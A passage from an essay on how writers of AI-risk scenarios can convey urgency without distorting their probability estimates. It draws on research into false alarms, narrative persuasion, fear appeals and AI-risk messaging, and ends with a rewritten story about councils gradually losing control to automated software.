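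Surveys give a more mixed picture. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. Residents were poor judges of that rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

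*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment, which avoids some of the problems of comparing counties. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

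On this evidence, one missed date probably wouldn't ruin the authors' credibility, though a long series of them might. But the comparison is loose, because people in Alabama still know tornadoes are real after a false alarm, while many readers of AI 2027 doubt that the danger exists. They could take an uneventful year as evidence that it doesn't.

How a failed forecast is explained will matter too. Philip Tetlock found that experts whose political forecasts failed often claimed to have been right about everything except the timing. That is a poor excuse from someone who gave only one date. AI 2027 has a better claim to it because it stated its uncertainty in advance, although a reader who saw only the title may not be impressed.

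### Two cases without a comparison

Nobody published a plain version of either scenario to a similar audience at the same time, so we can't tell whether the Citrini memo spread because of the 10.2% figure, the named companies, van Geelen's existing readership or the nervous market that week. We also can't tell whether AI 2027 spread because of the date in its title or the famous blogger among its authors.

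No one asked readers, before and after they read either text, how likely they thought its outcome was. The share prices and the Kalshi contract reflect trades, which people made for many reasons besides the memo.

The two cases can still show that certain things are possible, though not how often they happen. One news site's headline presented a scenario as a forecast despite the label in the scenario's preface. A contract can be named after a scenario but pay out for other reasons. Authors can describe their uncertainty honestly and still use a title that most people will read as a deadline.

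Both texts are also included because they became famous, and this selection makes dramatic devices look more effective than they are. Other writers have surely put exact dates and percentages into scenarios that drew few readers and no betting markets.

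## Ways to add urgency without changing the forecast

Climate scientists argued about how dramatic a warning should be long before anyone wrote AI scenarios. In 1989 one of them, Stephen Schneider, told *Discover* magazine that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including "the ifs, ands, and buts", but also want to make the world a better place. He said this required public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

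### The quarrel over Schneider's words

Critics repeated the passage for years as if it were a confession, usually without its last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009), a blog post, accuses the *Detroit News* of quoting it selectively in a hostile editorial. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, a newsletter for American physicists. He quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider never said. Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print.

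Schneider replied in the same newsletter that even the accurate extracts misrepresented him. He had been complaining that soundbites leave no time for caveats or the full range of threats. His critics also ignored his two remedies. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Loaded dice are a good example, since everyone knows they don't come up six every time. The other was to publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that the odds are a scientific question, but deciding what to do about them is a value choice.

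This didn't satisfy Paul Roman, a reader of the newsletter. In *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, he argued that the false quotation was crude but captured Schneider's meaning, because the real one still recommends scary scenarios with little mention of doubts. He wrote that scientists have no alternative to honesty, so they have nothing to balance it against.

Roman ignores the hope in the last sentence, but he has a point about the word "balance", which suggests that a writer may give up some honesty if the gain is large enough. Schneider's remedies are easier to defend because they let a writer be brief without misleading anyone.

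A scenario writer also has more room than Schneider had, and lack of space doesn't justify leaving the probability out of a text of several thousand words. But a journalist may reduce the scenario to a headline, as happened to the Citrini memo despite its label, so the main caveat should be short enough to fit in one, such as "a one-in-ten chance."

### When the public underreacts

The best case for exaggeration starts from the fact that most people do nothing about AI risk. Doing nothing also relies on a forecast that things will turn out all right, which few people have examined. If precautions require few resources and the loss would be permanent, frightening people too much may do less harm than leaving them complacent. Readers also discount warnings, so a writer who wants them to believe the risk is 10% may feel obliged to write as if it were 30%.

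Whether drama helps depends largely on whether it raises readers' estimate of the risk to the writer's own estimate or beyond it. Suppose that keeping trained staff would cost the country in the council story $60 million over fifteen years and would halve the 10% risk of permanent erosion. Suppose also that a reader values avoiding that outcome for certain at $10 billion. Keeping the staff is then worth 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million, far more than it costs. If the reader puts the risk at only 0.5%, they would value halving it at $25 million and reject the plan, so a story that raises their estimate to 10% leads to a better decision.

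A ban on the software would cost $3 billion and remove the whole risk. At the forecast probability of 10%, the ban is worth $1 billion, so someone who believes the forecast should oppose it. But a reader whose estimate has risen to 50% would value it at $5 billion and support it. In this example, the forecast is enough to justify keeping the staff, and exaggerating it only wins support for a ban that costs more than it is worth.

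A writer can't exaggerate only to complacent readers. If the right estimate is 10%, a story that adds ten percentage points to everyone's estimate corrects readers who started near zero but misleads those who started at 10%. Exaggerating to offset readers' discounting also stops working if many writers do it. Once readers learn that writers say 30% when they believe 10%, they will take an honest 10% to mean about 3%.

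Another objection is that readers have a right to decide for themselves how a forecast should affect their votes, money and careers. A writer may argue that a 10% risk deserves a large response, and readers may disagree. But a writer who inflates the probability instead makes that value judgement for them without saying so. As a rough test, a writer can ask whether a device would still work if readers were told why it was there. Readers can learn that Tom Reyes stands for a typical resident and still take an interest in him, but a crisis would lose its force if the writer admitted to adding it because the plain forecast was too dull.

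### How much a story adds

Stories have only a small measured persuasive advantage over plain arguments, which gives writers little reason to take these risks. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, all but two of them about health, that compared a story with a non-narrative message such as a brochure. The stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at later follow-ups, on average about two months afterwards. If half of a brochure's readers end up above some level of concern, an advantage of 0.14 means that about 56% of the story's readers do.

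In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on film, television and radio. Stories had an average effect of 0.24 compared with no message or an irrelevant one. Their advantage over a non-narrative message containing the same information was 0.23, but this figure comes from only 14 comparisons and has a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true advantage could be zero.

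Other reviews also suggest that the effect is small. Xu (2022) analysed 65 comparisons of stories with statistics and found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.016 between the type of evidence and persuasion. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, reports a correlation of 0.063 overall and no significant effect for printed stories. Scenario writers mostly work in print, where the evidence is mixed. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker analysed, printed stories had a larger immediate advantage than audio or video (0.23 against 0.08), though the difference could be due to chance.

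Neither Oschatz and Marker nor Rahmani and colleagues found that stories changed *beliefs* more than other messages did. Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.02 immediately after reading, and Rahmani and colleagues found one of 0.008. This is mildly encouraging for forecast accuracy, because it suggests that a story might make people care more than an essay would without also changing what they think is true. But the confidence intervals are wide, and a belief about cancer screening is very different from an estimate of what will happen by 2040.

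Few studies have tested whether a story makes people consider an issue more important, which is the effect a slow-erosion story most needs to have. Rahmani and colleagues found only four that compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one, and the results of those four were inconclusive. They found none that compared a story with a non-narrative message.

These reviews also compare stories with other kinds of message, but a scenario writer usually chooses between a plain story and a dramatic one. The four-sentence council story is already a kind of story, so the gain from adding a crisis could be smaller or larger than these figures.

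Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories' main advantage may be that they attract an audience. Participants in several studies enjoyed stories more than the alternatives, although no experiment in the sample both compared the two formats and let people choose whether to watch. If this is right, a writer can make a scenario more appealing through things that barely affect the forecast, such as a good first sentence, a person to follow or a scene in place of a summary. For example, the cake at the retirement party makes the council story easier to read without changing anyone's mind about a policy.

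### Fear and a feasible response

Fear is another source of urgency, but researchers disagree about how well it works. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts two meta-analyses. The first, from 2013, covered six studies and found that frightening messages had an effect only when people felt able to do something about the threat, and even then the effect was limited. The second, from 2015, covered 127 papers and found that fear appeals generally change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included a way to respond, and when they described the harm as severe and likely to affect the audience.

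Albarracín, who worked on the second meta-analysis, explained its limits in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). The studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not frightened people with calm people. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

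Telling readers that a harm will probably reach them makes a message stronger, but the writer of the council story thinks this one probably won't. The writer can still use the other two ingredients without exaggerating, by describing how bad a permanent loss of control would be and explaining what might prevent it.

It is hard to give readers something they can do about slow erosion. Jay Chooi told CBS News that "a lot of people feel very powerless" about gradual disempowerment, because solving it takes an effort from the whole of society. A story that ends by saying society must act gives its readers nothing specific to do. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, suggested a more specific approach to CBS News. She calls it "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at set points in a process even though the process would run faster without them. For example, council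 staff might process benefit payments by hand for one week a year, and a resident could ask for that at a public meeting.

The response needs its own estimate of how much it would reduce the risk. If the writer thinks the annual week would halve the risk, the story shouldn't imply that the week would eliminate it. Encouragement can't replace a remedy that works, since a later meta-analysis found that telling people they could act didn't change how much fear appeals affected their behaviour.

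### Messages about AI

Few experiments have tested messages about AI, and most of those messages are about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers want to build public demand for AI regulation and recommend campaigning on everyday concerns. For a writer describing how people gradually lose influence, though, following that advice would change the subject, since this can happen even if people keep their jobs.

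Another fear is that extreme warnings distract people from ordinary ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its present effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, and the headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from the immediate harms.

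This is better evidence than the critics of doomsday talk have offered, but a headline gives readers only brief exposure. Slow erosion also falls between the two categories, because it starts with present uses of AI and ends in a permanent loss.

A whole evening on the subject seems to have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard book talk in March 2026 at which Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

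The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the event had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they felt the speaker expected them to. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. The study does show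 that estimates can rise after a discussion that includes objections, but not whether a one-sided talk would have raised them more.

Written arguments had no clear effect on experts in another study. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and randomly assigned each one of four short readings: a sober excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the rise. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

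Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. In the written comments, one participant complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Readers like these might take a plain scenario more seriously than a dramatic one.

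### Real cases and ordinary ones

A real incident can add urgency without adding a prediction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. They also think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected the public because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

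One argument for using stories of present harm is that they are useful "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. But forecasters should try to prevent people from making that mistake. A true story can misrepresent a risk as badly as an invented one if the writer leaves out how often such harm happens.

The incident also has to illustrate the danger in the forecast. The breach of Hugging Face was real, but it involved rogue agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to the council story. From 2016 the government used an automated comparison of tax and benefit records to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme relied on crude averaging, not AI. It ended after legal challenges, and a royal commission later investigated it. A writer who uses this case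 should include the ending, because the council forecast is about losing the ability to make that kind of correction.

CBS News instead used an ordinary, imaginary case. Readers picture themselves running Hammer Co., a small manufacturer. They have known their workers' families for years and don't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys Hammer Bots, which make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers just want the cheapest hammer, so the readers replace their staff to avoid going out of business. The article then extends the story to every company and job, and raises the question of how long it would take people to forget the finer points of hammer-making.

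The tension comes from a decent person's choice under the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so readers learn the right cause. Putting the reader in charge may also help, since the As-If Machine made policy problems feel closer by having people write about themselves. The example has weaknesses, though. The bots never make mistakes, which the forecast doesn't require, and the story is mostly about jobs, so the rest of the article has to explain what happens to democracy. The story also gives no probability.

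Ordinary cases are harder to write than takeovers, and writers may choose takeovers for that reason. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but don't make it "where the greatest risk lies".

### Deadlines for action

A deadline for action is the date when a remedy will become unavailable or much more expensive, whereas most deadlines in scenarios are dates for the disaster itself. A writer can often work out a deadline for action from the assumptions behind the forecast.

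Suppose that in 2026 a council has forty people who can pay claimants by hand, paying every claimant takes fifteen of them, and five retire each year. The number left after *n* years is 40 − 5*n*, which reaches fifteen in 2031. If training a replacement takes two years, the council must start training by 2029.

This deadline is near, but the forecast doesn't include a crisis in 2029, so a quiet year wouldn't make the forecast wrong. Readers who doubt the deadline can check it by counting the staff.

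This kind of deadline has some of the drawbacks that Asayama and colleagues found in climate deadlines. Politicians can ask for extensions, and residents who hear that the date has passed may give up. The writer can make residents less likely to give up by saying what a late start would require. In 2033 the council might have to bring back retired officials or hire from abroad, which would be expensive but possible. It is unclear whether such a deadline moves readers as much as a date for a disaster.

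### Several endings

The writer estimates a 20% chance of slow erosion and expects half of those cases to be permanent. These estimates already imply three endings. In ten countries like the one in the story, about eight would keep control of their councils, one would lose control and regain it, and one would lose it for good.

Counting countries should make the estimate easier to follow, since Tversky and Kahneman's students made fewer errors when they thought about 100 men than about percentages. It also helps prevent the mistake made by Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities added up to 158%, because the countries divided among the outcomes must add up to ten.

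Support theory implies that the endings need comparable space as well as correct numbers. A writer could at least give the good ending as much space as the bad one, though giving it eight times as much would be tedious.

A scenario that ends well can also create urgency, because it shows what prevented the harm. For example, an auditor in one country might notice in 2028 that nobody has overruled the software for months, and councils restart their training courses. Readers see that the remedy can work and that somebody had to ask for it in time.

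### Labels and notes

Telling readers that a story is fiction is the simplest safeguard, but it did not reduce the story's effect in the best-known test of the idea. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Some believed the story was fiction and others believed it was a true report. Students who became more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to it, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

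Oschatz and Marker found a similar result across studies. Immediately after reading, fictional stories had an advantage of 0.07 standard deviations over non-narrative messages, compared with 0.09 for non-fictional stories. This evidence is weaker because the studies also differed in other ways.

A label such as "fiction" or "scenario" shows only that the events haven't happened, which readers of a story set in 2038 already know. It doesn't indicate whether such events have a 1% or a 50% chance of happening, so even readers who take the label seriously can't use it to correct their estimates.

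Disclaimers are also an unreliable way to tell readers which class of scenarios a story represents. Christiano included a clarification in *What failure looks like*, and Wei Dai, a careful reader, missed it. Saying only that other things could go wrong is also vague. The experiment with the car that wouldn't start suggests that naming two or three of the other scenarios would work better, though readers may still remember only the one they read as a story.

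In a more useful note, the writer would say which parts of the story they believe. For the 2038 version, they might say that the decline in trained staff is the forecast, that a crisis would happen in about three in ten cases of erosion, and that the supplier and the date are invented. Green and Brock didn't test notes like this, so their result doesn't show that such notes would fail. But it suggests putting the information where an absorbed reader will see it, such as beside the scene or in the narrator's words, because a preface is easy to forget.

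### The council story, rewritten

Here is the council story again with these methods. As before, all the numbers are invented.

> In 2026 forty people at Tom Reyes's council can pay every claimant without the software. The job takes fifteen. Five of them retire each year, and the finance director has cancelled the training course, because the software costs less than they do and makes fewer mistakes.
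>
> Could the council still manage without it? In 2030, yes. In 2031, just. In 2032, no.
>
> Tom doesn't notice, because his payments arrive on time. In 2031 he and nine hundred neighbours petition to keep the evening bus, and within a minute they all receive a courteous refusal. Residents won about one campaign in four in the 2020s. They have won none since 2030. By 2040 they can elect whomever they like and the budget comes out the same.
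>
> Of ten countries like this one, about eight will keep control of their councils. One will lose control and win it back at great expense. One will end up like Tom's. Most countries that lose control will have no crisis to warn them.
>
> Training takes two years, so a council in this position has until 2029 to restart it. Any resident can ask how many of its staff could still pay everyone by hand.
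>
> (Tom, the bus and the staff numbers are invented. The loss of trained staff and of residents' influence is the forecast, and the odds are the writer's own judgement.)

Because it is longer, the story is less likely than the original to come true exactly as written, but a reader who believes all of it will still put the chance of permanent erosion at about 10%. That reader will also know to watch the number of trained staff and what happens to local campaigns, and won't be reassured by a year without a crisis. The yes-or-no answers create the same kind of contrast as the lake graphs, and they follow from the retirements, so the story needs no extra event. The finance director has a role in the story but isn't a villain.

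Some readers will relax when they see that eight in ten countries keep control. They are entitled to, although people insure their houses against fires that have much less than a one-in-ten chance of happening. The new version is also less exciting than the one in which the payments stop, so it may attract fewer readers.

None of the studies described here compared plain and dramatized versions of the same slow-erosion story, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the original four sentences, the 2038 crisis or the version above, then ask how likely the outcome is, how it ranks against other problems and what would change their minds. They could repeat the questions a month later. A separate test could let people choose which version to read.
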